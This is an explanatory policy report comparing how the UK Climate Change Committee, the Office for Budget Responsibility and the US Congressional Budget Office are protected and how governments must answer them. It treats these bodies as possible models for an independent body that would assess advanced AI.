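# Independent statutory advisory bodies and the government's duty to respond: the UK Climate Change Committee, the Office for Budget Responsibility and the US Congressional Budget Office as models for assessing advanced AI

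## What are these bodies, and what does a duty to respond require?

An independent statutory advisory body is a public organisation of experts that a legislature creates by law and that ministers do not direct. Abolishing one normally requires another law. Such bodies publish analysis, often looking a decade or more ahead, on questions on which a government has reasons to prefer a comfortable answer. Some laws add a duty to respond, which requires the government to publish an answer to the body's report or recommendations, usually by a deadline.

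UK ministers must answer the Climate Change Committee (CCC). The Treasury must reply to only some of the work of the UK Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), and that obligation rests largely on a document that the Treasury itself writes. Nobody in the US government has to answer the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Although the three often appear together as examples of experts whom ministers must answer, their arrangements differ, and anyone who wants a similar body for advanced AI has to decide which one to copy.

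### The three bodies

Parliament created the Climate Change Committee (CCC) in the Climate Change Act 2008. It advises the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland on cutting greenhouse gas emissions and preparing for a changing climate. Its main advice is on carbon budgets, the legal caps on UK emissions over five-year periods, which ministers set about twelve years ahead. Every year it also sends Parliament a progress report assessing whether the government is on course and recommending what to do next. The CCC's *Corporate Plan 2025 to 2028* (2025) lists a staff of about 60 and indicative funding of £8 million for 2025/26. Other countries have adopted the idea, and the think tank Institute for Government, in *Committee on Climate Change*, cites Ireland's council of 2015 and New Zealand's commission of 2019 as examples.

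The OBR dates from 2010, and the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gave it its legal basis. It is the UK's official forecaster and a fiscal council, meaning an independent public body that forecasts or checks a government's finances. At least twice a year, at the chancellor's request, it publishes a five-year forecast of the economy and the public finances. It also judges whether the government is keeping to its fiscal rules, which are the government's own limits on borrowing and debt. Each year it reports on whether the public finances are sustainable over a longer period. Around 50 officials do this work under a three-member committee, according to the Institute for Government's *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)*.

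The CBO is an older and much larger fiscal council. Congress founded it in 1974 to get budget figures from outside the president's budget office, and it works for congressional committees, chiefly the two Budget Committees. According to its introductory guide, it has about 270 staff and usually produces about a thousand cost estimates a year (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). A cost estimate, or "score", shows how a bill would affect federal spending, revenue and deficits. The CBO also publishes ten-year budget projections, which assume that current law stays in place, and thirty-year projections.

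### Optimism and postponement

Before the OBR, the Treasury made the forecasts and the chancellor signed them off. A chancellor gains from an optimistic forecast because higher expected growth means higher expected tax revenue, which leaves more room to spend or cut taxes without appearing to break any limit. According to the Institute for Government, the Treasury's forecasts were consistently over-optimistic. Andy King, a former member of the OBR's governing committee, has called the new arrangement a guard against "politically motivated wishful thinking".

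Independence removes that motive, but it does not make forecasters skilled. The OBR's forecast errors have been smaller on average than the Treasury's were in the decade before the OBR was created, but the OBR has persistently overestimated productivity growth since 2010.

Postponing costs is a harder problem, because it can happen even when nobody distorts the numbers. Economists call it time inconsistency, which means that a plan that looks best when a government makes it no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose a government can spend £10 billion on flood defences that will prevent £16 billion of damage some years later, and ministers count anything after the next election at half its value. If they schedule the work for the next parliament, both the cost and the benefit fall after the election, so they weigh £5 billion against £8 billion and promise to build. When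 that parliament arrives, the £10 billion counts in full, but the avoided damage still falls after the next election and counts for only £8 billion. So ministers postpone the work to the following parliament. They can sincerely make the same promise every time and still never build defences that would have left the country £6 billion better off.

Ministers here favour postponement by only £2 billion. An outside body cannot change the weight they give to the future, but it can make delay less attractive now by publishing the loss and making them account for it. If they would pay more than £2 billion to avoid that embarrassment, they build the defences. Had the defences prevented only £12 billion of damage, ministers would favour postponement by £4 billion, and the same embarrassment might not be enough to change their decision. On this reasoning, publicity should change close decisions more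 readily than those with a wide margin.

A similar pattern appears in British budgets. HM Treasury's *Government Response to the 2024 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025) cites an OBR finding that, since 2010, chancellors have almost always responded to forecasts of lower borrowing with tax cuts or extra spending, but to forecasts of higher borrowing with a mixture of tightening and loosening. The Treasury adds that this asymmetry contributed to rising debt. This was easy for ministers to admit in 2025, since it mostly concerned their opponents' years in office, and the period included shocks that might have led any government to borrow.

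Confidential advice does little against either temptation, because a minister can leave a private memo unanswered without anyone outside government knowing it exists. Once advice is published, outsiders can see whether the minister has replied, and a minister with a duty to respond breaches it by not replying.

One reason for a government to accept the inconvenience of an independent fiscal body is that lenders like it. In *The OBR*, a submission from the Resolution Foundation think tank, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) point to evidence that independent fiscal institutions help to reduce government borrowing costs.

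### The parts of the design

Independence involves several protections, and a law can grant some without the others. All three bodies have a legal existence of their own, but their remits differ sharply. The CCC recommends actions, while the CBO makes no policy recommendations, on the ground that policy choices involve value judgments that are not its to make. The OBR is more restricted still. Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, it must have regard to the government's policies but "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be".

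Of the three bodies, the CCC has the strongest claim to a reply but, on paper, the least protection from government control over who runs it. The UK department for energy and the three devolved governments sponsor the CCC and appoint the members of its main committee, so governments choose the people who judge their progress. The chancellor chooses the OBR's leaders, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee can veto both their appointment and their dismissal. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint the CBO's director for four years, and the executive branch has no part in the choice.

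Funding may matter more than any of this. Laura van Geest, who once ran the Dutch government's forecasting bureau and led the 2025 external review of the OBR, argued in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that a budget too small for the work is a bigger risk to a fiscal council than the sacking of its head. A sacking is very visible, she said, while an underfunded body fails at its job and loses its reputation. The Treasury has promised the OBR funding at least three years ahead. The CCC's budget for 2025/26 was still subject to its sponsors' agreement when it published its plan, and the CBO asks Congress for money every year.

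A forecaster also needs information that the government holds. The OBR can see policies still in development, which an outside economist cannot, and it depends on government departments for some of its modelling. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told the same hearing that his analysts talked regularly with civil servants in the executive branch but made their own revenue projections, and that he never spoke to the head of the president's budget office. He wanted the two sides to stay strictly separate and exchange only technical information.

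The right to publish involves control over both content and timing. The OBR decides what its reports contain, but the chancellor commissions its forecasts. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then chancellor, announced a large package of tax cuts without requesting a forecast, although the OBR had indicated it was ready to supply one. Parliament has since changed the law. The CBO gives committees confidential estimates while they draft a bill, but it publishes all its formal cost estimates and analytic reports. If a member of Congress withdraws a request for a report that is nearly finished, the CBO releases it anyway.

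The duty to respond is separate from a body's other protections. A body can have all of them and still have no right to a response, which is roughly the CBO's position.

### Grades of response

Under the weakest arrangement, the body publishes its work and the government doesn't have to respond. A stronger arrangement requires the government to publish a reply but sets no date for it. Adding a deadline stops the government from delaying its reply, which is the easiest way to evade the duty.

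Even with a deadline, ministers can reply in generalities. The Treasury took nine months to answer the OBR's September 2024 sustainability report, within its one-year limit. Its reply consists largely of spending plans and reforms that the government had already announced, and contains no debt projection of its own. Van Geest told MPs that people find such replies superficial. By contrast, the UK government's response to the CCC's 2025 progress report included tables in which central departments and the devolved governments responded to the committee's recommendations.

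The wording of the law partly explains that difference. Part 2 of the Climate Change Act, *The Committee on Climate Change*, requires the Secretary of State to respond to "the points raised" in each progress report and to lay the response before Parliament, which formally presents it and makes it public. The committee makes specific recommendations that ministers can accept or refuse. Because the OBR cannot compare alternative policies, its reports give the Treasury much less to accept or refuse.

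A stronger rule is comply or explain, which requires the government to follow the advice or publish its reasons for not doing so. Under the Climate Change Act, ministers who set a carbon budget at a different level from the one the CCC recommended must publish their reasons. A similar rule for economic forecasts appears in HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility Autumn 2025* (2026), the latest version of the document that sets out the fiscal rules and guidance on the OBR's remit. The government uses the OBR's forecasts as its own in the Budget, and if it disagrees with them it will explain why to Parliament.

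At the far end of the scale, rules make the body's numbers part of the decision, and nobody needs to write a reply. A member of Congress can object that a bill breaks the chamber's rules. This objection, called a point of order, can block the bill unless the chamber waives it. CBO estimates help the Budget Committees decide whether a budget objection holds. The CBO calls its estimates advisory because Congress can use them to enforce its rules but doesn't have to. In Britain, the OBR's forecast determines whether the chancellor's plans meet the fiscal mandate, the main fiscal rule in UK law, although the Treasury can rewrite the mandate.

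| Grade | CCC | OBR | CBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reply, no fixed date | Goes further: its progress reports have a deadline | Yes, for its report on welfare trends | No |
| Reply by a deadline | Yes, by 15 October in the year of the progress report | Yes, within a year of the sustainability report | No |
| Reasons for departing from advice | Yes, for the level of a carbon budget | Yes, for disagreement with its forecasts | No |
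| Numbers built into the decision | No: its recommended cap binds no one until ministers set it in law | Yes, in the test of the fiscal mandate | Yes, through the rules of Congress, which can use other figures |
| Where the reply duty sits | Act of Parliament | Mainly the Treasury's Charter | Nowhere |

This report calls the OBR's case partial because of the last row of the table. On the page where it posted the *Government's response to the 2017 Fiscal risks report*, the OBR describes the Treasury as "legally committed to respond". The commitment is real, but it comes from the Charter, which the Treasury drafts and the House of Commons approves. The 2011 Act has sections on the OBR's main duty, its reports and its right to information, but none on a government reply. A future Treasury could weaken the commitment by revising the Charter, whereas ministers who wanted to end their duty to answer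 the CCC would have to ask Parliament to amend an act. Even so, the Secretary of State can by order extend the October deadline for responding to the CCC.

### What AI assessment means

AI assessment means judging what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks follow, and whether the government is prepared for them. Judging capability is mostly measurement. One measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the government unit that tests advanced models. Judging risk means forecasting, which resembles the work of the OBR and the CBO. A verdict on preparedness would look more like a CCC progress report.

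A duty to respond is best suited to assessments of how prepared the government is. Ministers can accept or dispute a finding that they have no plan for a particular danger. They have much less to respond to when a body publishes a test score or a probability, unless that body is also allowed to recommend what to do.

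## How does the Climate Change Act make ministers answer the Climate Change Committee?

The Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to respond to the CCC only when they set a carbon budget that differs from its recommendation or when it publishes its annual progress report. On most other subjects, they need only take its advice into account.

The Act separately requires the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible for energy and climate, to prepare policies for meeting the carbon budgets and report them to Parliament. The committee has no formal part in that process, but these are the duties campaigners have enforced in court.

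| Subject | What the CCC provides | What ministers owe |
|---|---|---|
| Level of a carbon budget | Advice, at least six months before the deadline for setting it | Take the advice into account, and publish reasons for choosing another level |
| Use of carbon credits towards a budget | Advice | Take it into account |
| Progress in cutting emissions | A report every year | Reply to the points raised by 15 October |
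| Risks from a changing climate | Advice before each five-yearly government assessment | Take it into account |
| Progress in adapting to those risks | An assessment every two years, inside the progress report | Reply by the same October date |
| The government's own carbon plan | Nothing that the Act requires | Prepare policies and report them to Parliament |

### Who chooses, pays and instructs the committee

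Under Schedule 1 to the *Climate Change Act 2008*, the four governments that sponsor the committee appoint a chair and between five and eight other members. They must consider whether the committee as a whole has experience of nine subjects, from climate science and economic forecasting to business competitiveness. Parliament has no vote on the appointments. The governments set each member's term, which is five years for recent appointees, and can reappoint members when it ends. The committee chooses its chief executive, but the governments must approve the choice.

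The UK's four governments can jointly remove a committee member who goes bankrupt, misses meetings for six months without permission or is, in their opinion, "unable or unfit" to do the job. The last ground is loose, but a hostile minister in London could not remove a member alone.

The rules on funding are looser still. Under Part 2 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, each government may give the committee grants of any amount, on any conditions it thinks fit. The Act sets no minimum and does not guarantee funding beyond the current year.

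Ministers can also issue guidance, which the committee must consider, and directions, which it must obey. After consulting the devolved governments, the Secretary of State can direct how the committee carries out its work on carbon budgets and progress reports. The committee's strongest protection is that no direction may cover "the content of any advice or report", although ministers can influence who sits on it and how much it can spend.

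The committee must tell the Secretary of State about its current and planned work on request, and must let authorised officials inspect its documents. It may gather information and commission research, but Part 2 does not give it the OBR's right to demand material from government departments.

### Advice on the level of a carbon budget

Ministers must set each carbon budget by 30 June in the twelfth year before the five-year period begins, and the CCC must advise them at least six months before that. The CCC must recommend the overall level of the budget, how far the UK should rely on carbon credits (which count emission cuts made elsewhere), how to divide the effort between sectors covered by emissions trading and the rest, and which sectors offer particular opportunities to cut emissions. It must give reasons for its advice and publish it as soon as reasonably practicable.

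Section 10 of the Climate Change Act requires the minister and the committee to consider the same list of matters, including climate science, technology, and the likely effects on competitiveness, public borrowing, fuel poverty and energy supplies. A minister who rejects the committee's recommended carbon budget because of its cost therefore cannot claim that the committee was free to ignore cost. They may still weigh cost differently, and either may consider matters not on the list.

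Section 9 of the Act contains the comply-or-explain rule. Before putting a carbon budget to Parliament, the Secretary of State must take the committee's advice into account, which means considering it properly but not necessarily following it. The Secretary of State must publish reasons only if the budget is set at a different overall level from the one the committee recommended, and can publish them in any manner. This section doesn't require ministers to explain why they departed from the committee's advice on sectors. The same rule applies to changes in the 2050 target, which ministers raised in 2019 from a cut of at least 80% to one of 100%.

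Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the carbon budget, which is set by order, a form of secondary legislation. If a minister wanted a weaker budget than the committee recommended, Parliament would vote with the committee's number and an official statement of disagreement already published.

### The seventh carbon budget, from advice to vote

The most recent budget covers 2038 to 2042, so ministers had to set it by 30 June 2026. The CCC could have waited until the end of 2025 to advise them, but it published its advice in February 2025, recommending emissions 87% below 1990 levels by 2040. This gave the government more than a year to examine the advice, as *Analysis* by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a think tank, points out.

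The government used some of that time to invite the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee to examine the advice, which the Act does not require. The MPs opened their inquiry in September 2025 and recommended that the government accept the CCC's level, but most of their criticism concerned delivery. Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government* reports their warning that the public might withdraw its consent if some households bore costs early while the benefits came later. The MPs wanted ministers to move some policy costs from electricity bills to general taxation and to publish an assessment of which groups might lose most. They also complained that contradictory decisions, such as airport expansion, made net zero look like a "conditional ambition".

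On 2 June 2026 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, laid the draft order before Parliament. His written statement (Miliband, 2026) set the budget at the level the CCC had advised, 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This unit converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The budget averages 107 million tonnes a year. If that is 13% of the 1990 figure, emissions in 1990 were about 820 million tonnes. Both figures include the UK's share of international aviation and shipping.

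Miliband owed no explanation under section 9 because he accepted the level the committee recommended. He still published an impact assessment, which compared different levels and concluded that the CCC's was the most credible. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's press release of the same day, *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action*, described the target as endorsed by both the CCC and the Environmental Audit Committee. Agreeing with an independent body lets ministers present a contested target as the experts' choice as well as their own, so their agreement is weak evidence that the advice changed anyone's mind. This government might well have chosen a similar number without it.

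The order met more resistance in the Lords than in the Commons. On 16 June the Lords committee that examines secondary legislation drew the order to the House's attention as politically or legally important, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026 Work package* (2026). A week later the Lords defeated the government by 61 votes to 60 on an amendment by Lord Moynihan. The amendment, quoted in UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), regretted that the order would raise energy prices, speed up deindustrialisation and require fewer livestock. It added this regret to the motion approving the order but did not block the order. Lord Deben, who chaired the CCC until 2023, was the only Conservative to vote against the amendment.

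The Commons approved the order on 24 June by 332 votes to 94, according to Ayes and Noes' compilation of parliamentary votes, *How do MPs vote on Environment / Climate?* The BusinessGreen journalist Michael Holder reports in *'A decisive moment'* that Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported it, while the Conservatives, who have pledged to repeal the Act, and Reform UK opposed it. MPs had handled the previous carbon budget in a small committee, without a full debate in the chamber. This time they debated the order together with two related measures, as the opening speech in Westminster Brief (2026) shows. One includes international aviation and shipping in carbon budgets from the sixth onwards, and the other limits the use of carbon credits so that the UK meets its fifth budget through cuts at home.

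MPs voted on the target before they had seen the plan for reaching it, because the Act puts the steps in that order. Miliband promised a delivery plan as soon as reasonably practicable after Parliament had set the level. He argued that a robust package of policies takes time to develop, and that existing policies would already provide most of the cuts needed. This order makes it easier for a government to accept expert advice, since it can agree to a target years before anyone has to pay for it, and the main disagreement may come later, over the plan.

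### The progress report and the reply

The committee can take up that later disagreement in its annual progress report. Under section 36, the CCC must give Parliament and the devolved legislatures its views on how much progress the UK has made towards its carbon budgets and the 2050 target, how much more is needed, and whether the UK is likely to meet them. The report is usually due by 30 June. In the second year after a budget period ends, the deadline is 15 July, and the report must also explain how the UK met or missed that budget.

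The CCC's 2026 report came out in the same week as the votes on the seventh carbon budget. Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026), published on 24 June, summarised the report's main message as a call for faster electrification to lower bills and strengthen energy security. The Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026), the notice for a later hearing, said more bluntly that the CCC had found the government was not moving fast enough and needed a more ambitious plan to electrify the country. So on the day MPs approved the target for 2038 to 2042, they also had a new official finding that the government was cutting emissions too slowly.

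The government has until 15 October 2026 to reply. Without waiting for the reply, the Environmental Audit Committee called the CCC's chief executive, Emma Pinchbeck, to give evidence on 9 September. By then the UK had a new prime minister, and the notice for the session said MPs were likely to ask about the CCC's messages to the new prime minister and the new energy and environment secretaries. A change of minister does not remove the duty to reply, because the Act places it on whoever holds the office of Secretary of State.

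Before replying under section 37, the Secretary of State must consult the devolved governments on a draft. If the CCC reports on the last permitted day in June, the government has 107 days, including the summer holidays, to consider the findings, agree a position between departments, consult and publish. In years when the committee reports in mid-July, the reply is still due on 15 October, so the government has only 92 days.

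### Late replies

Ministers have not kept to this timetable. The UK government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee’s (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 Recommendations* (2023) is dated 30 March 2023, 166 days after the deadline. The reply to the 2023 report came on 26 October, 11 days late. The list *Government responses to the Committee on Climate Change (CCC) annual progress reports* (2016) shows that the government posted its reply to the 2025 report on 29 October 2025. That was also after the deadline, but the minister could have laid the document before Parliament earlier.

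The Secretary of State can extend the period by order, so a late response is not necessarily unlawful. The order follows the negative procedure, which means it becomes law unless either House votes it down. The *Climate Change Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008), written by the government to accompany the law, give the example of a future climate treaty that requires a change to the date of the CCC's report. The power is wide enough to cover other reasons, but the drafters evidently had timetable changes in mind rather than departments falling behind.

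It is unclear whether ministers used the power to extend the deadline for their 2022 or 2023 reply. The current text of *Part 2 The Committee on Climate Change* still gives 15 October, which suggests that nobody has moved the deadline permanently, but an order giving extra time for one year's reply could have left that text unchanged. If ministers made no order, they broke the law in both years.

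Even then, very little would have followed. Part 2 contains no penalty for a late reply. Ministers must still respond after missing the date, and the breach ends when they do. Someone could in principle seek judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public authority has acted lawfully. But such cases usually take months to reach a hearing, and the 11-day delay of 2023 would have ended long before then.

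For nine months after the CCC's 2022 progress report, MPs had no official response to hold ministers to. When the response arrived, the next progress report was due in three months, so the CCC had little time to judge whether the government was doing what it had just promised.

Northern Ireland's 2022 climate act sets a different kind of deadline. According to the explanatory note on *Section 47*, the responsible department must respond to any points the CCC raises within six months of receiving a report, so a late report does not reduce the time for an answer. Six months is more realistic for a government that has to consult other governments. UK ministers' reply to the 2023 report would have met that deadline comfortably, but their reply to the 2022 report would have been three months late, counting from 30 June 2022, the latest date for the CCC's report that year.

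Giving ministers longer to reply also has a drawback, because a reply just before Christmas comes too late for the autumn's decisions on tax and spending. Advanced AI changes faster than climate policy, so an answer that took six months could be obsolete before ministers gave it.

### Climate risk and adaptation

The Act also covers preparing for the effects of climate change, such as floods and heatwaves, but has no equivalent of a carbon budget for this. Part 4 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* requires the Secretary of State to lay an assessment of the risks to the UK before Parliament at least every five years. The CCC advises on the assessment at least six months before it is due. Ministers must take the advice into account, but they do not have to publish reasons if they reach a different view of the risks.

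After each risk assessment, the government must produce a programme that sets out its objectives, its policies for meeting them and a timetable. According to the Climate Change Committee (CCC), this programme covers England, and the devolved governments produce their own. Every two years, the CCC assesses progress on the programme in its annual report. According to the Explanatory Notes, the government's October reply must also cover these points. The government therefore has the same duty to respond on adaptation as on emissions, although the other rules on adaptation are weaker.

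A dedicated sub-committee supplies much of the expertise. The four governments appoint its chair and at least five other members, who need not sit on the main committee. The CCC can therefore bring in specialists on, say, flooding without also having them assess energy policy.

The Secretary of State can postpone the risk assessment without an order, but must publish the reasons and name a new date. Parliament therefore cannot vote the delay down. To extend the deadline for their reply under section 37, ministers need an order that Parliament can reject, but they do not have to give reasons. A law could require both the order and the published reasons.

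Adaptation is a closer parallel to AI assessment than carbon budgets are, because it concerns uncertain dangers and the government's readiness for them, neither of which a single number can measure. The CCC can judge whether ministers have carried out their adaptation programme, but ministers choose its objectives. A government with modest aims can therefore make good progress against its own programme and still leave the country badly prepared, unless the committee also criticises the aims.

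### What the courts have enforced

The Act's most demanding duty, in section 4, requires the Secretary of State to keep emissions within each carbon budget. But nobody can prove that a government has missed a budget until the budget period is over. According to the Explanatory Notes, final figures arrive only in the second year after the period ends, which is 2044 for the seventh budget.

Sections 13 and 14 apply much earlier. Section 13 requires the Secretary of State to prepare policies that he or she considers sufficient to meet the budgets already in law. Section 14 requires the Secretary of State to report to Parliament on those policies and their timescales as soon as reasonably practicable after ministers set a new budget. The campaign groups Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project have twice won High Court cases under these sections.

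In July 2022 the court ruled on the Net Zero Strategy, which the government had published the previous October. Officials had calculated that the policies whose effects they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. The minister's briefing did not show how much each policy contributed or how the government would make up the remaining 5%. Mr Justice Holgate held that the minister therefore lacked information he needed to decide whether the plan was good enough, which breached section 13. The published strategy also left out the 95% figure and other details Parliament needed to assess it, which breached section 14.

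However, the judge did not accept that the quantified policies had to add up to 100%. A minister could rely on judgement for the remainder, as long as the briefing gave a proper basis for it.

The government published a replacement, the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan, in March 2023. In May 2024 Mr Justice Sheldon ruled that it was unlawful too, upholding four of the campaigners' five grounds. The Secretary of State had approved the plan on the assumption that every policy would deliver all its expected emissions savings, but his officials' advice did not support that assumption. He had also received too little information about the risks to individual policies.

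The court did not decide in either case whether ministers had answered the CCC properly. Under section 13 the minister must conclude whether the policies are sufficient, and judges are used to examining whether a decision-maker had enough information and reasoned sensibly from it. Section 37 requires only a response to the points raised. A minister can satisfy it by disagreeing, and a court would be reluctant to decide whether the disagreement was persuasive. Campaigners could perhaps argue that a reply that ignored a recommendation altogether was not a response to that point, but the two rulings do not settle the question.

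Ministers seem to have treated the court's deadline differently from the deadline for replying to the CCC. After the first case, the court gave the government until the end of March 2023 to produce a new plan, and the government met that deadline by publishing the plan on 30 March. Its long-overdue reply to the CCC has the same date, though officials may simply have wanted to release their climate documents together.

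The government published its third plan for the sixth carbon budget in October 2025, more than four years after Parliament approved the budget. In the House of Lords in March 2026, Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb asked whether the government's policies would meet the budget. The energy minister, Lord Whitehead, acknowledged "several legal challenges" and replied that the Secretary of State had carried out a full and rigorous assessment of the new package, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. The delivery plan for the seventh budget will have to meet the same legal test.

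## How is the Office for Budget Responsibility protected, and when must the Treasury explain itself?

The law that set up the OBR gives it control over its own conclusions, but the Treasury's promises to respond to it appear only in the Charter for Budget Responsibility. Even so, an OBR forecast can change tax and spending decisions in a Budget by billions of pounds, because governments have set fiscal rules that are judged against it.

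### What the 2011 Act protects

The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gives the OBR the main duty of examining and reporting on the sustainability of the public finances, which broadly means whether the government could continue its present policies without debt growing ever larger. This duty includes producing forecasts, an annual sustainability report and a yearly check on the accuracy of earlier forecasts. The OBR must publish these reports, lay them before Parliament and set out their main assumptions and risks.

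Section 5 gives the OBR "complete discretion" over how it does this work, as long as it acts objectively, transparently and impartially. Under section 6, the OBR must follow any guidance the Treasury puts in the Charter, but that guidance cannot cover the OBR's methods. A chancellor can therefore decide when the OBR publishes a forecast and whether the forecast extends more than five years ahead, but cannot tell the OBR to assume faster productivity growth.

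The government calculates what each new tax or spending measure will cost, and the OBR scrutinises the figure. Under HM Treasury's current *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the OBR states whether it agrees with the costing, disagrees, or has had too little time or information to judge. Without the last option, a department could submit a doubtful costing just before the Budget in the hope that the lack of scrutiny would go unnoticed.

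Section 9 entitles the OBR to any government information it reasonably needs, and to an explanation from whoever holds it. Other laws can limit this right, and the OBR does not seek tax records that identify a person. The right is also of little use when the OBR does not know what to ask for. The current Charter partly addresses this by requiring the Treasury to tell the OBR, before each forecast, about departments under pressure to overspend.

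George Osborne, the chancellor who created the OBR, gave MPs a veto over the appointment and dismissal of its leaders to leave "absolutely no doubt" about its independence, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The committee added that the same argument might apply to other independent bodies whose chairs the government appoints, which would include the CCC. However, the veto does not let MPs speed up a nomination. The Treasury took more than six months to nominate the current chair, Jonathan Haskel, whom the committee approved in July 2026.

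The Act's main restriction bars the OBR from considering alternative policies. The OBR can report that pension costs are pushing up debt, but it may not work out how much a higher pension age would save unless the government has adopted one. In 2010 the Treasury Committee wanted the law to let the OBR examine political parties' fiscal policies. The government replied that the OBR should not be seen to "arbitrate between alternative" policies, and Parliament passed the restriction. This keeps the OBR out of election campaigns, but it also means voters never see its view of the opposition's proposals.

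### Promises in the Treasury's own document

In 2010 the Treasury Committee recommended against a law requiring ministers to use the OBR's forecasts. It thought that leaving ministers free to return to their own forecasts might discourage the OBR from being too pessimistic, but warned that using this freedom would damage the OBR's credibility, perhaps fatally. HM Treasury's *Government response to the House of Commons Treasury Committee 4th Report* (2010) agreed that the law should not bind ministers, and promised that any government that disagreed with a forecast would have to explain the disagreement to Parliament.

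The wording of that promise is identical in the 2017, 2023 and current versions of HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility*. The Treasury's other promise, to respond to the OBR's work on long-run risks, has changed each time, and so has the fiscal mandate.

| Charter | If ministers disagree with the forecast | Reply on long-run risks | Fiscal mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Explain why to Parliament | Within a year, to a fiscal risks statement due at least every two years | Borrowing, adjusted for the economic cycle, below 2% of GDP by 2020-21 |
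| January 2023 | Explain why to Parliament | At "a subsequent fiscal event", to the annual sustainability report | Debt falling as a share of GDP by the fifth year of the forecast |
| February 2026 | Explain why to Parliament | Within a year, to the annual sustainability report | Day-to-day budget in surplus in 2029-30, later in the third year of the forecast |

The 2023 version extended the Treasury's duty to reply to cover an annual report, but removed the deadline. It allowed the Treasury to reply at "a subsequent" fiscal event (a Budget or similar statement), which need not be the next one. The redrafting may reflect a recent change in the OBR's own publications. According to its *Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (2025), the OBR has published its work on long-run projections and fiscal risks as one annual report since July 2022. The Treasury loosened its own obligation without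 amending an act, and a later Treasury tightened it again in the same way. The current Charter also requires the Department for Work and Pensions to respond to the OBR's report on welfare trends, which neither earlier version did.

The Commons must approve each new Charter, but a government with a majority can expect to win that vote. To change its guidance to the OBR, the Treasury must also publish a draft at least 28 days before laying the new Charter before Parliament. On a plain reading, this notice period does not apply to the Treasury's promises about its own conduct.

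The promise to explain a disagreement may have lasted because it requires so little of ministers. It has no deadline or prescribed form, and it applies only when they reject a forecast. A chancellor who complains about the OBR in interviews but uses its numbers in the Budget does not have to give Parliament an explanation.

The duty to reply produces a document every year. The UK government answered the July 2025 report before the end of that year, well within the time limit. But in the *Government Response to 2025 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025), as in the previous reply, ministers relied heavily on what they had already done, including their fiscal rules, their new law on OBR scrutiny and their plans for public investment.

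### How a forecast forces a decision

The current mandate requires the government's revenue in 2029-30 to exceed its day-to-day spending, which excludes investment. Headroom is the amount by which the forecast surplus exceeds the target.

Suppose the OBR expects the economy to be worth £3,500 billion in the target year and the government to collect 40% of that, or £1,400 billion. Planned day-to-day spending is £1,390.1 billion, which leaves a surplus, or headroom, of £9.9 billion. The OBR then lowers its forecast for productivity growth and expects the economy to be 1% smaller, or £35 billion. If the government still collects 40%, it loses £14 billion of revenue. With spending unchanged, the £9.9 billion surplus becomes a £4.1 billion deficit.

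The government is now on course to break its own rule, although no minister has changed any policy. The chancellor has to find at least £4.1 billion from higher taxes or lower spending to meet the rule, and £14 billion to restore the original headroom. With headroom of £23.6 billion, the same £14 billion revision would leave £9.6 billion, and the chancellor would not have to act.

Both starting figures come from recent OBR forecasts. Rachel Reeves left £9.9 billion of headroom in her first Budget as chancellor, and small changes in the OBR's forecasts then led her to announce tax rises that the government had promised to avoid, according to City AM's *Labour peer tells Reeves not to use headroom as ‘piggy bank’*. The Business Times' *UK finance minister vows to keep fiscal position stable through economic storms* (2026) reports that her successor, John Healey, inherited £23.6 billion, the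 figure in the March 2026 forecast. By his October 2026 Budget, conflict in the Middle East had raised the interest on government debt. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts the extra cost at an average of £14 billion a year. Healey let the headroom fall to £15 billion and rejected broad tax rises. If he had started with Reeves's £9.9 billion, the same £8.6 billion fall would have left him £1.3 billion.

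The pressure on a chancellor therefore depends on the headroom as well as the forecast. In September 2026 Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, responded to critics who accuse the OBR of controlling ministers. The OBR's forecasts matter more when the government operates on "razor-thin margins", she said in the committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), and chancellors choose those margins. In April the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee had called the OBR a referee and likewise rejected the idea that it polices policy. Both committees are legally right, since ministers may disagree with the OBR and carry on. But a chancellor who has promised to obey a rule and left almost no headroom will still feel constrained when the forecast worsens.

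### Moving the target

A chancellor who is about to miss the target can also suspend the rule or replace it.

The Treasury can suspend the fiscal rules only in an emergency or a significant negative shock to the economy. Under the 2023 Charter, it could suspend them and make a statement to Parliament. Under the current version, the chancellor must ask the OBR how severe the shock is and how it might affect the public finances, and the OBR also sends its answer to the Treasury Committee. The chancellor then has to justify the suspension to Parliament and, at each later fiscal event, present a plan for ending it. The OBR can't block a suspension, but MPs would have its assessment if a chancellor invented an emergency.

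To replace a fiscal rule, the government needs a new Charter, a Commons vote and an explanation of the change. These requirements have not been much of an obstacle, as the table's three different mandates show. Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR until late 2025, told MPs that British fiscal rules last less than two years on average. City AM's *Made to be broken?* reports that he said no mandate had lasted long enough for anyone to compare it with actual results, which would mean that chancellors have only ever been tested against forecasts.

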